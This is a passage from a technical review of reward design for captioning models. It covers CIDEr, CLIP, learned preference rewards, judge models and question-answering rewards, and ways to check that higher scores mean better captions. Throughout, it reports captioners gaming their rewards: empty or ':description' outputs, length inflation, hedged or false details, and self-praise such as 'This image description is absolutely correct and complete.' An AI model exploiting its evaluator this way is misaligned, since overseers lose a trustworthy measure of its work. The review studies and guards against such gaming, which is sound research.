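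Most later work has taken the approach in the third row. On captions like those in the collection, the network's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.52 with the human ratings. When the researchers gave this reward a large weight, the captioner produced the same output for every image, such as an empty string or a single full stop. The network scored these outputs above 0.9 out of 1, because nothing in its training data showed that an empty caption is worthless. A similar gap in BLEURT led the translation model to answer unrelated sentences with a hotel review.

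The off-policy method avoids this failure because every score it uses comes from people. But it learns nothing about captions outside the rated collection, so if training removes the rated mistakes and the model starts making new ones, someone has to collect ratings again.

### Similarity scores and preferences for audio captions

A reward can also compare the caption with the image directly. CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, scores how similar any image and text are. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho et al., 2022) used this score in place of CIDEr. The captions became more detailed but also ungrammatical, with repeated words. Matching images to captions seldom depends on grammar, so CLIP's training does little to make it penalise such faults. Cho and colleagues added a grammar reward by training CLIP's text component to recognise captions they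 had deliberately damaged, for instance by repeating or shuffling words. The retrieval reward in *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* had led to the same kind of repetition when its weight was large.

Hegde and colleagues combined a similarity model with human preferences for audio captions. CLAP, the audio counterpart of CLIP, turns a recording and a caption into a list of 512 numbers each. The researchers trained a small network to compute a reward $r$ between 0 and 1 from both lists. It learned from pairs of captions for which people had picked the better one, by the formula

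$$P(\text{people prefer caption 1}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A lead of 0.2 thus means a predicted preference of 73 percent. The public data supplied only about 2,400 training pairs because the researchers kept only those on which all four annotators agreed. They collected 4,424 more for their company's own recordings. They also added pairs with one caption from an unrelated recording, to teach the network to reject captions of the wrong sound.

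They then trained a captioner with SCST on this reward, and the captions grew longer without getting better. Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward once the caption's length $L_c$ exceeds an expected length $L_e$ of 13:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \alpha\left(1 - \frac{L_e}{L_c}\right)\max(0,\, L_c - L_e)$$

With α = 0.4, the value used for the public data, a caption of length 15 loses 0.11 and one of length 20 loses 0.98, nearly the whole reward.

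In the listening test, annotators heard each recording and chose between the old model's caption and the new one's. The table compares their choices with those of the learned reward:

| Recordings | Learned reward favours the new caption | People favour the new caption |
|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps, ordinary | 51.8% | 48.0% |
| AudioCaps, difficult | 59.1% | 53.9% |
| Company's own, ordinary | 64.5% | 53.4% |
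| Company's own, difficult | 69.9% | 59.1% |

On all four sets, the reward scored the new captions higher more often than people preferred them, by 4 to 11 percentage points. People chose the new captions clearly more than half the time only on the last set. The difficult recordings were also ones the old model had captioned badly, so any different caption had an advantage. More preference data did help, since people chose the new captions for ordinary AudioCaps recordings only 43.6 percent of the time when the reward was trained on half as many public pairs.

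### Judge models and length

Vision-language models can write descriptions several hundred words long. Two good descriptions of that length may share few phrases, so n-gram overlap is a poor measure of their quality. A second vision-language model can instead score each description against the image, without human captions or ratings.

*CapRL* tested two judge models by using each to train the same captioner, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with GRPO. When the judge was UnifiedReward, a model built to score images and text, the captions kept getting shorter until the captioner wrote only ":description". The paper attributes this to the judge's training data, which included many short captions that name only the main objects. When the judge was Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself, it gave higher scores to wordy captions, and the captioner learned to write long passages that had nothing to do with the image.

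GRPO makes even a slight bias of this kind dangerous because it divides the difference between each caption's score and the group's average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose five captions of one image are equally good, but each is 20 words longer than the last and the judge adds 0.01 for every 20 extra words, so the scores run from 0.70 to 0.74. After the division, the captions get −1.4, −0.7, 0, 0.7 and 1.4. A judge with ten times the bias would produce the same numbers. Real differences in quality hide the bias in many groups, but they favour long captions in some groups and short ones in others, while the bias always favours longer captions.

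A much stronger judge did not solve the problem. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) used Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, a large Google model, to score whole captions from 0 to 10. Training on these scores made the captions shorter, with fewer false claims but more missing facts. A short, cautious caption gives a judge less to fault. On a benchmark of detailed description, the score for stating the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 37.0 when the judge also saw a reference caption, and to 31.1 when it saw only the image.

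### Scoring a caption by the questions it answers

*CapRL* replaces the judge's opinion with a test. If a caption is accurate and detailed, someone who can't see the image should be able to answer questions about it from the caption alone. Training works as follows:

1. A large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes multiple-choice questions about each image.
2. A smaller one, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, tries each question with and without the image. The researchers keep a question only if the model gets it right with the image and wrong without it, which removes questions that common sense can answer. About 75,000 images remain.
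3. The captioner samples several captions for an image.
4. A text-only language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reads one of the captions and answers questions drawn at random, with the answer options shuffled each time.
5. The share of correct answers is the caption's reward, and GRPO updates the captioner.

For $N$ drawn questions $q_k$ with correct answers $a_k$, the reward for caption $c$ is

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{answer}(c, q_k) = a_k\big]$$

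If a question asks for the colour of a frisbee, a caption that includes "a red frisbee" earns the point. Writing ":description" would earn only the points the text model gets by guessing. Drawing several questions matters because the text model tends to favour certain answer positions. In a smaller experiment, raising $N$ from 1 to 4 improved the average test score from 47.3 to 48.4.

The main test, called Prism, also has a text-only model answer questions from captions. The table gives averages over 11 sets of questions, which include charts, diagrams and photographs:

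| Captioner | Reward | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Scores from UnifiedReward | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Scores from Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Question answering | **48.3** |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | None | **48.3** |

On Prism, the small captioner matched a model 24 times its size. But Prism works almost exactly like the reward, and its answering model is a fine-tuned version of the one used in training. The result is like a CIDEr-trained captioner scoring well on CIDEr, although the questions are new.

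*CapRL* also ran a more independent test, training new vision-language models on a million of its captions or on a million from each of two existing datasets. The models averaged 59.7 on 12 benchmarks with *CapRL*'s captions and 57.1 with the better of the other two datasets. When the captioner redescribed that dataset's images, the average rose to 59.9, so the gain comes from the captions and not from the choice of images. Compared with that dataset's original captions, *CapRL*'s own million helped most on MM-Vet, a benchmark that combines several visual skills (50.0 against 40.2), and on infographics (56.2 against 49.4). They led to a slightly lower score on GQA, a benchmark of everyday photographs (61.6 against 62.5).

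### Captions that grow to cover more questions

The captioner's input doesn't include the questions the text model will get, so it scores best by mentioning everything that might come up. An extra sentence often lets the text model answer correctly instead of guessing, and it rarely lowers the score.

*CapRL++* (2026), which extends the method to video, describes the result. Without a limit, captions kept getting longer during training, with much redundant text, until more than 30 percent hit the maximum length and broke off. The researchers added a reward for staying within a budget:

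$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L \le 2048 \\ 1 - \dfrac{L - 2048}{1024} & \text{if } 2048 < L \le 3072 \\ 0 & \text{if } L > 3072 \end{cases}$$

Here $L$ is the caption's length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The total reward is the share of correct answers plus a weighted $R_{\text{len}}$ and, for videos, a small term for well-formed timestamps. With the length term, caption length stabilized and test scores stayed about the same, so much of the extra text had not helped even with answering questions.

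The budget of 2,048 tokens is generous, at roughly 1,500 English words, and a false statement within it lowers the reward very little. Suppose each question has four options and the text model always answers according to the caption. If the caption doesn't mention a detail, the text model picks the right answer by chance a quarter of the time. Naming the detail therefore raises the expected reward whenever it has more than a 25 percent chance of being correct. In the surfing example, the threshold for naming a place under CIDEr-D was 29 percent. A false detail that no question asks about doesn't lower the reward.

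The video results fit this reasoning. A language model compared the captions with detailed references and measured recall, the share of reference details that a caption mentions, and precision, the share of the caption's own statements that hold up:

| Test | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
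| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

The trained model covered much more, but the share of its claims about objects failing the check rose from about 20 to 29 percent. The researchers attribute this partly to real errors, which become more likely in longer captions, and partly to true details that the references leave out.

For still images, the evidence is mixed. In *CapRL++*'s own test, coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7 and factuality from 79.3 to 80.5. Using a different test, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *CCCaption* that *CapRL*'s captioner was slightly less accurate than the model it started from (66.9 compared with 67.8). When they trained on question answering alone, the reward kept rising, but late in training correctness dropped markedly, much as the gold score did in the overoptimisation experiments.

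### Balancing completeness against false claims

Tang and colleagues define the two qualities in terms of facts. If $B_x$ is the set of facts in the image and $B_y$ the set of facts that the caption states, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{|B_x \cap B_y|}{|B_x|} \qquad \text{correctness} = \frac{|B_x \cap B_y|}{|B_y|}$$

Nobody can list every fact in a picture, so any reward has to estimate both. Three rewards from 2026 do this in different ways. One way to compare them is by how sure a captioner must be of a detail before mentioning it raises the expected reward.

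*CCCaption* adds a weighted check of the caption's claims to the question-answering reward:

$$R = 0.05\,R_{\text{comp}} + 0.95\,R_{\text{corr}}$$

$R_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of five questions that a model can answer from the caption. For $R_{\text{corr}}$, the program splits the caption into at most five claims, and a vision-language model scores each from 0 to 1 against the image. One more answered question raises the reward by 0.01, while one false claim among the five lowers it by up to 0.19. If a correct detail would answer a question and a false one would be caught, mentioning a detail raises the expected reward only when the captioner is more than 95 percent sure of it. However, a long caption contains many more than five claims. If it contains 50 and the program checks five at random, a false claim lowers the reward by only 0.019 on average, and the threshold drops to about 66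 percent.

*ClaimDiff-RL* uses a reference caption to find claims worth checking. The judge, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, lists the $D$ differences between the caption and the reference, which Gemini also wrote. It checks each difference against the image and records errors on either side, including omissions. Minor, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.6. With $E$ as the caption's weighted errors and $E_{\text{ref}}$ as the reference's, the two versions of the reward are

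$$R_{\text{relative}} = \frac12 - \frac12 \cdot \frac{E - E_{\text{ref}}}{1.6\,D} \qquad R_{\text{own errors}} = 1 - \frac{E}{1.6\,D}$$

The fraction in the relative version stays between −1 and 1. Suppose the judge finds eight differences between a caption and its reference, with weighted errors of 3.6 for the caption and 2.25 for the reference. The caption then adds a detail that the reference lacks. The judge records a minor omission by the reference if the detail is true, and a severe error by the caption if it is false. A true detail raises the relative reward by 0.041 and a false one lowers it by 0.050, so adding the detail raises the expected reward if it is more than 55 percent likely to be true. With the version that counts only the caption's own errors, a true detail raises the reward by 0.031 and a false one lowers it by 0.080, so the threshold is 72 percent. This matches the experiments,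 in which the relative version produced fuller captions and the other version steadily reduced false claims.

Captioners can also avoid errors by being vague, so *ClaimDiff-RL* lowers the reward of a caption that uses phrases like "possibly" or "A or B" too often. The severity weights set the balance directly. In a test without the penalty for vagueness, the relative reward gave these averages per caption:

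| Severity weights | False claims | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCap*, also compare the caption with a reference and let the image settle disagreements, but their judge gives three scores from 0 to 10:

$$R = 0.05\,s_{\text{correctness}} + 0.04\,s_{\text{completeness}} + 0.01\,s_{\text{text}}$$

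If a right guess gains a point of completeness and a wrong one loses a point of correctness, guessing raises the expected reward when the guess is more than 56 percent likely to be right. The text score covers fluency and conciseness, and penalises self-praise such as "all elements have been described".

Lu and colleagues argue that even a poor reference can train a good captioner, because it works like a random spot check. Suppose that an image contains 50 facts, the reference mentions 10 of them at random, and the caption makes five errors. In their model, an error comes to light only if it concerns something the reference mentions. The chance that all five escape is

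$$\frac{40}{50}\cdot\frac{39}{49}\cdot\frac{38}{48}\cdot\frac{37}{47}\cdot\frac{36}{46} = 0.31$$

With a reference of only five facts, the chance rises to 0.58. The pressure to avoid errors is weaker, but having none is still best. The argument depends on the reference being a random sample of facts, but real references tend to mention the same prominent things, so a captioner could learn that errors about the background go unnoticed.

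Tang and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both retrained their captioners with half of the reward missing. The first two columns of figures are for *CCCaption* on a benchmark of images that contain text, and the last two are for *VCap* after one round of training:

| Rewarded | *CCCaption*, questions answered | *CCCaption*, claims supported | *VCap*, coverage | *VCap*, factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
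| Neither (before training) | 50.2 | 82.3 | 71.3 | 76.3 |
| Completeness only | 47.9 | 81.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 |
| Correctness only | 40.5 | 83.6 | 72.9 | 81.0 |
| Both | 55.3 | 83.1 | 74.0 | 81.5 |

Rewarding completeness alone never improved correctness in these tests. Rewarding correctness alone lowered *CCCaption*'s score on the questions by nearly ten points but did not reduce *VCap*'s coverage, so the two aims don't always conflict. With both rewarded, *CCCaption*'s average over nine sets of questions rose from 50.1 to 52.8, but its average for supported claims rose only from 70.2 to 70.6. One reason may be that the captioner started from the same model that checks the claims, Qwen3-VL-2B, which is likely to overlook many of the mistakes it would make itself. *VCap* gained more, reaching 74.2 for coverage and 86.4 for factuality after a second round that used new references written by the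 captioner from the first. *ClaimDiff-RL*'s relative version raised the average on the detailed-description benchmark from 69.5 to 71.5, while training on whole-caption scores lowered it to 67.9 or less.

These rewards still depend heavily on reference captions. When Lu and colleagues hid the reference from the judge, training no longer improved the average score on the test used for *VCap*'s figures in the table. Hiding the image lowered it by only half a point. As an evaluator in *ClaimDiff-RL*, Gemini found 1.52 false claims and 0.80 missing facts per caption with a human reference, but only 0.97 and 0.44 in the same captions without one. The judges seem to detect many errors only when they can compare the caption with another text.

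### How many of these results come from people?

*CapRL*, *CapRL++* and *CCCaption* report no human ratings of their captions. Other models judged all the captions, including in a test that compared *CCCaption*'s with those of older systems. Tang and colleagues note that this test's rankings agree closely with human preferences. But the test dates from March 2025, before *CapRL* and *CCCaption*, so the agreement may not hold for captioners trained with these newer methods.

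*ClaimDiff-RL* had three experts review about 300 of the labels its judge, Gemini, gave for false claims and missing facts. They found 87 percent of the labels correct, but people did not check the captions themselves. Gemini also wrote the references and supplied the reward, so a captioner that had learned to exploit Gemini's errors would score well in the evaluation too. A second judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with Gemini only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.54 for the number of false claims per caption and 0.33 for missing facts.

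Lu and colleagues went further. For 500 images, a model listed possible omissions and false claims in captions from *VCap* and four larger systems, and human annotators decided which were real:

| Captioner | Real omissions | Real false claims | Mean rank per image | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VCap* | 4,137 | 494 | 2.27 | 1,511 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 4,289 | 442 | 2.85 | 497 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6,964 | 576 | 2.81 | 446 |
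| GPT-5.4 | 7,997 | 996 | 3.58 | 372 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9,749 | 593 | 3.47 | 351 |

*VCap* has the best rank and about one confirmed false claim per caption, which is few for such long texts. But the annotators worked for the research team and saw only the problems that a model had proposed by comparing captions with one another, so they may have missed errors in details that only one caption mentions. The test also doesn't include the captioner as it was before training, so it can't show how much the reward contributed.

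When Lu and colleagues compared pairs of captions, *VCap*'s reward agreed with the human ranking 61.1 percent of the time. They compared this with 50 percent for random choice, but they counted ties as agreement, which would also raise the random rate above 50 percent. The human ranking covers only omissions and errors, and the annotators were not asked whether they would rather read 1,511 words about a picture or 372.

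## How can one check that a higher score means better captions?

Human ratings are expensive, so it makes sense to find the faults that a program can detect before asking people to look for the rest. For a captioner trained on CIDEr or another metric, the checks run roughly from cheap to costly:

1. Find out exactly how the training code computed the reward.
2. Count fragment endings, repetitions and caption lengths.
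3. Delete the artefacts and score the captions again.
4. Score the captions with metrics of a different kind that played no part in training.
5. Have people compare the captions, blind, with those the same model wrote before reinforcement learning.
6. Repeat the comparison at several points in training.

### The code and the captions

The most important detail in the code is whether the reward and the rarity weights both counted the end-of-sentence token. A SacreEOS signature records this, though the code is better evidence. When Hu and colleagues classified published systems, they also accepted a complete set of captions for the test or validation images as evidence. The few examples in a paper are much weaker evidence. Even if half of a system's captions are broken, four captions chosen at random will all be intact 6 percent of the time, and authors seldom choose their examples at random.

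The captions scored before and after training should also be generated for the same images with the same decoding method. These checks cannot reveal a flaw in the metric itself.

The second check needs only the captions. A short script can count those that end in words such as "a", "the" or "with", those that repeat a phrase, and those that share whole sentences with captions of other images. People repeat words too, so the counts are useful only when compared with the same counts for the reference captions and for the model before reinforcement learning. *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) describes captioners that wrote self-praise for most test images, including "This image description is absolutely correct and complete." Counting shared sentences would find that failure in seconds, but it would miss a fluent caption that mentions a bench that isn't in the image.

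Deleting the fragments and rescoring the captions shows how many points the fragments contributed, but one training run is not enough. On the validation images, Hu and colleagues' models trained without the end token scored 0.9 points lower on average than their counterparts once the fragments were deleted, but in one of the four pairs, the model trained without the token still scored 0.6 points higher. A researcher with only that pair might have concluded that leaving out the token helped. This check also covers only faults that a script can delete, not omissions such as a missing colour.

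### Metrics that training did not use

A held-out metric may share the trained metric's flaw, as METEOR, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L did with broken endings. SPICE isn't a reliable check for invented objects, since Rohrbach and colleagues found that two captioners could have similar SPICE scores but different hallucination rates. It is safer to use a separate check for each kind of fault, such as CHAIR for invented objects, an error detector like the one in FENSE for broken sentences, and a retrieval model for generic captions. The retrieval model should differ in design from any model that supplied the reward.

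Even a metric that works quite differently from the training metric can mislead. Huang and colleagues trained vision-language models of three sizes on ROUGE-L, using captions written by GPT-4V as references. They then scored the models' captions with SPECS, which compares a caption directly with the image, without references. For 500 images, they also had GPT-4.1 choose between each model's captions from before and after training.

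| Model size | ROUGE-L | SPECS | GPT-4.1 prefers the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 27.0 → 28.1 | 67.5 → 72.5 | 40.8% |
| 3 billion | 25.7 → 28.7 | 68.0 → 77.1 | 50.8% |
| 7 billion | 27.3 → 28.9 | 69.6 → 77.5 | 58.4% |

SPECS rose by 5 to 9 points in all three cases, while GPT-4.1's verdict on the captions ranged from clearly worse to clearly better. GPT-4.1 showed no preference in the case where SPECS rose most. Either SPECS and ROUGE-L both reward something that GPT-4.1 doesn't, or GPT-4.1 misjudged these captions. Huang and colleagues ran a human study, but it left out the ROUGE-L models, so it can't show which explanation is right.

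Several held-out metrics can also rise together for the same bad reason. The reward in *BalCapRL* has three parts, which score the truth of claims, coverage of a reference caption and quality of language. The table shows the results without the language part. DCScore checks a caption's individual claims, CaptionQA tests how many questions a model can answer from the caption, and in CapArena a model chooses between captions from different systems.

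| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| All three parts | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Without the language part | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |

A paper that reported only DCScore and CaptionQA would have presented the last captioner as the best of the three. Caption length is easy to measure, and the jump in length is a warning that the higher scores may not mean better captions.

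Model judges do not reliably settle which captions are better either. *BalCapRL* reports that *CapRL*'s captioner scores lower than its starting model on CapArena (−50.6 compared with −34.0). When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare the same two models directly, using CapArena's method, it judged *CapRL*'s captions better for 59.4 percent of the images in one dataset and 45.4 percent in another.

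### A blind comparison by people

In a blind comparison, raters see an image with two captions in random order and don't know which model wrote which. The most informative comparison is with the same model before reinforcement learning, because comparing with another system mixes the effect of the reward with differences in design and data. Huang and colleagues' annotators saw captions labeled "A" and "B" and could declare a tie. They chose the 7-billion-parameter *RubiCap* model's captions in 70 percent of its comparisons with four other sources, including its own starting model.

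The annotators commented that the starting model usually mixed Chinese, Japanese or Arabic text into its English captions. Some of the trained model's advantage in that result may therefore come from sticking to English rather than from describing pictures better, which one couldn't tell from the vote counts alone.

Having people rate accuracy, coverage and fluency separately, as in THumB, can show whether one improved at the expense of another. Detecting generic captions requires a task such as having people use the caption to pick out the right picture.

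### How many images the comparison needs

Suppose that people find 38 percent of captions acceptable before training and 42 percent after. How many images would a study need to detect that difference?

The calculation assumes a random sample of images and one yes-or-no verdict per caption, such as the majority view of three raters. The significance level is the usual two-sided 5 percent, and the chance of detecting the difference if it is real is set at 80 percent. These two choices give the constants 1.96 and 0.84 in the normal approximation.

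If each captioner gets its own images, the number needed per captioner is

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = 7.84\times\frac{0.2356+0.2436}{0.04^2} \approx 2{,}350$$

or 4,700 images in all.

If both captioners describe the same images, only those where the verdicts differ matter. Let $b$ be the share of images where only the new caption is acceptable and $c$ the share where only the old one is. The difference to detect is $b - c = 0.04$, and the number of images is approximately

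$$n \approx 7.84\times\frac{b+c}{(b-c)^2} = 4{,}900\,(b+c)$$

| Design | Images where verdicts differ | Images needed | Captions to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate images | – | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| Same images, unrelated verdicts | 48% | 2,360 | 4,720 |
| Same images | 30% | 1,470 | 2,940 |
| Same images | 20% | 980 | 1,960 |
| Same images | 10% | 490 | 980 |

Testing both models on the same images greatly reduces the number of images needed, because some images are easy for both models and others are hard for both. A pilot with 100 images gives a rough estimate of how often the verdicts on the two models differ.

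Liu and colleagues found a four-point advantage for SPIDEr with 490 images. Their test used four grades, which carry more information than yes or no. If it had used yes-or-no verdicts, and the verdicts on the two captioners had differed on 20 percent of images, a study of that size would detect a real four-point lead only about half the time. With 200 images, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way, so finding no difference would not rule out a four-point lead. Detecting a two-point lead with the same reliability as a four-point lead takes four times as many images.

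Extra raters make each verdict more reliable, but they don't substitute for more images. Counting three ratings of one caption as three independent results exaggerates the evidence. The calculation also applies only to two particular trained models, so researchers need to repeat the training with several random seeds to draw a conclusion about the training method.

### Where the ratings stop rising

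Researchers can check whether the captions were better halfway through training by saving the model at several points and having people rate each saved version's captions of the same images.

*ClaimDiff-RL* tracked errors on 160 images with human captions throughout training. When the reward was a score for the whole caption, the reward rose and false claims fell steadily, but the captions left out more facts. Checking only the reward and false claims would have missed this. Because Gemini counted the errors, these results can't show when human ratings would have stopped rising.

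Picking the best of several checkpoints also introduces a small Goodhart effect. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good, people judge captions of the same 500 images from each, and the verdicts for any two differ on 20 percent of images. The best-looking one will then score, on average, 1.6 percentage points above the mean of the five by chance alone. Judging the chosen checkpoint on new images removes this bias. If several checkpoints are too close to separate, the earliest is the safer choice because the model has had less time to exploit the reward.

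### Damaging captions on purpose

Researchers can also test a metric before using it as a reward. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning*, damaged human captions in three ways. They swapped in captions from other images, shuffled words, and replaced words with random ones. They gradually increased the amount of damage $\gamma$ from 0 to 100 percent and measured the area under the curve of the average score $s$:

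$$R = \int_0^1 s(\gamma)\,d\gamma$$

Each metric was scaled so that an undamaged caption scores 1, and the metrics were compared by the area under the curve of score against amount of damage. The area is 1 for a metric whose score stays at 1 despite the damage and 0.5 for one whose score falls in a straight line to zero, so lower is better. CIDEr and SPICE did well at rejecting captions from similar images but worse at detecting damage to sentence structure.

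Cui and colleagues' metric is a network trained to tell human captions from machine ones. The first version did this very well, but it also gave high scores to shuffled sentences, random words and human captions of the wrong picture. Adding damaged captions to the training data largely fixed this. It also raised the metric's correlation with human judgments of 12 entries in the 2015 COCO challenge from 0.82 to 0.94. CIDEr's correlation was 0.44. But Cui and colleagues tested the metric on the same three kinds of damaged captions they had trained it on, so the test doesn't show how it would handle a new kind. They say that gaming remains a concern.

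A useful test includes damage that a captioner might learn to produce, such as an added "with a", a repeated phrase or a likely but absent object. Shuffled or random words would not have exposed the fragment endings, because they usually break n-grams and lower CIDEr, whereas adding "in the", as in the surfing example, can raise it. The share of damaged captions that score higher than their originals matters more than the average score. If one kind of damage lowers the score of 95 captions in 100 and raises it for the other five, the average can fall even though the captioner can still learn the damage from those five.

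Other tests change one fact and keep the sentence fluent. *BEiTScore* (2026) uses GPT-4o to make the verbs or numbers in a correct caption wrong and leave the rest intact. *MSD-Score* (2026) uses pairs of captions where one has a single controlled error. But *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (2023) points out that artificial errors may be easier to recognise than those that models make, and it takes its wrong captions from a model's answers to questions about the images.

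A good metric should also ignore changes that don't affect the quality of the caption. In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested five metrics that compare a caption with the image, one of them a language model judge. Most of the captions were simple templates such as "There is a [object]." Flipping the picture top to bottom raised scores by 6 to 8 percent, and moving the object from the top left to the bottom right raised them by 7 to 9 percent. Three annotators compared the two versions in each of 480 pairs, and the majority had no preference in 96.6 percent of cases. For two captioners whose average scores differed by 0.7 percent, such edits reversed their order in up to 37 percent of cases, so small gains on these metrics are weak evidence of better captions. A correction that subtracts the measured sensitivity to these edits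 roughly halved that sensitivity.

### Optimising against the metric

Damage tests cover only the faults that someone has thought of, while an attack uses a program to search for new ones. *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?* (2025) has a language model rewrite captions and counts an attack as successful only if the new caption gets a higher CLIP score than the original, has a different meaning and keeps similar wording. Without the condition on meaning, a harmless paraphrase with a higher score would count as a success.

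The last test imitates the training. The quicker version applies best-of-n sampling to an ordinary captioner, and the fuller version trains a small captioner on the metric. In both, people then read the highest-scoring captions beside their images. If a fault affects 5 percent of these captions, someone who reads 60 of them has a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If it affects 1 percent, they need to read about 300 for the same chance.

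A pilot run with a small captioner doesn't always predict how a larger one will behave. Huang and colleagues trained captioners of three sizes on the same reward, a judge model's score from 0 to 10 relative to a reference caption. GPT-4.1 chose the trained 7-billion-parameter model's captions over the starting model's 67.2 percent of the time. The 3-billion and 2-billion models ended up producing the self-praising captions, which GPT-4.1 chose only 7.8 and 9.0 percent of the time. A pilot with either small model would have exposed a real flaw in the reward, though not one that the larger model exploited in this experiment. A more capable captioner may also exploit flaws that a small one can't, so a pilot that shows no problems doesn't replace the checks on the final model.
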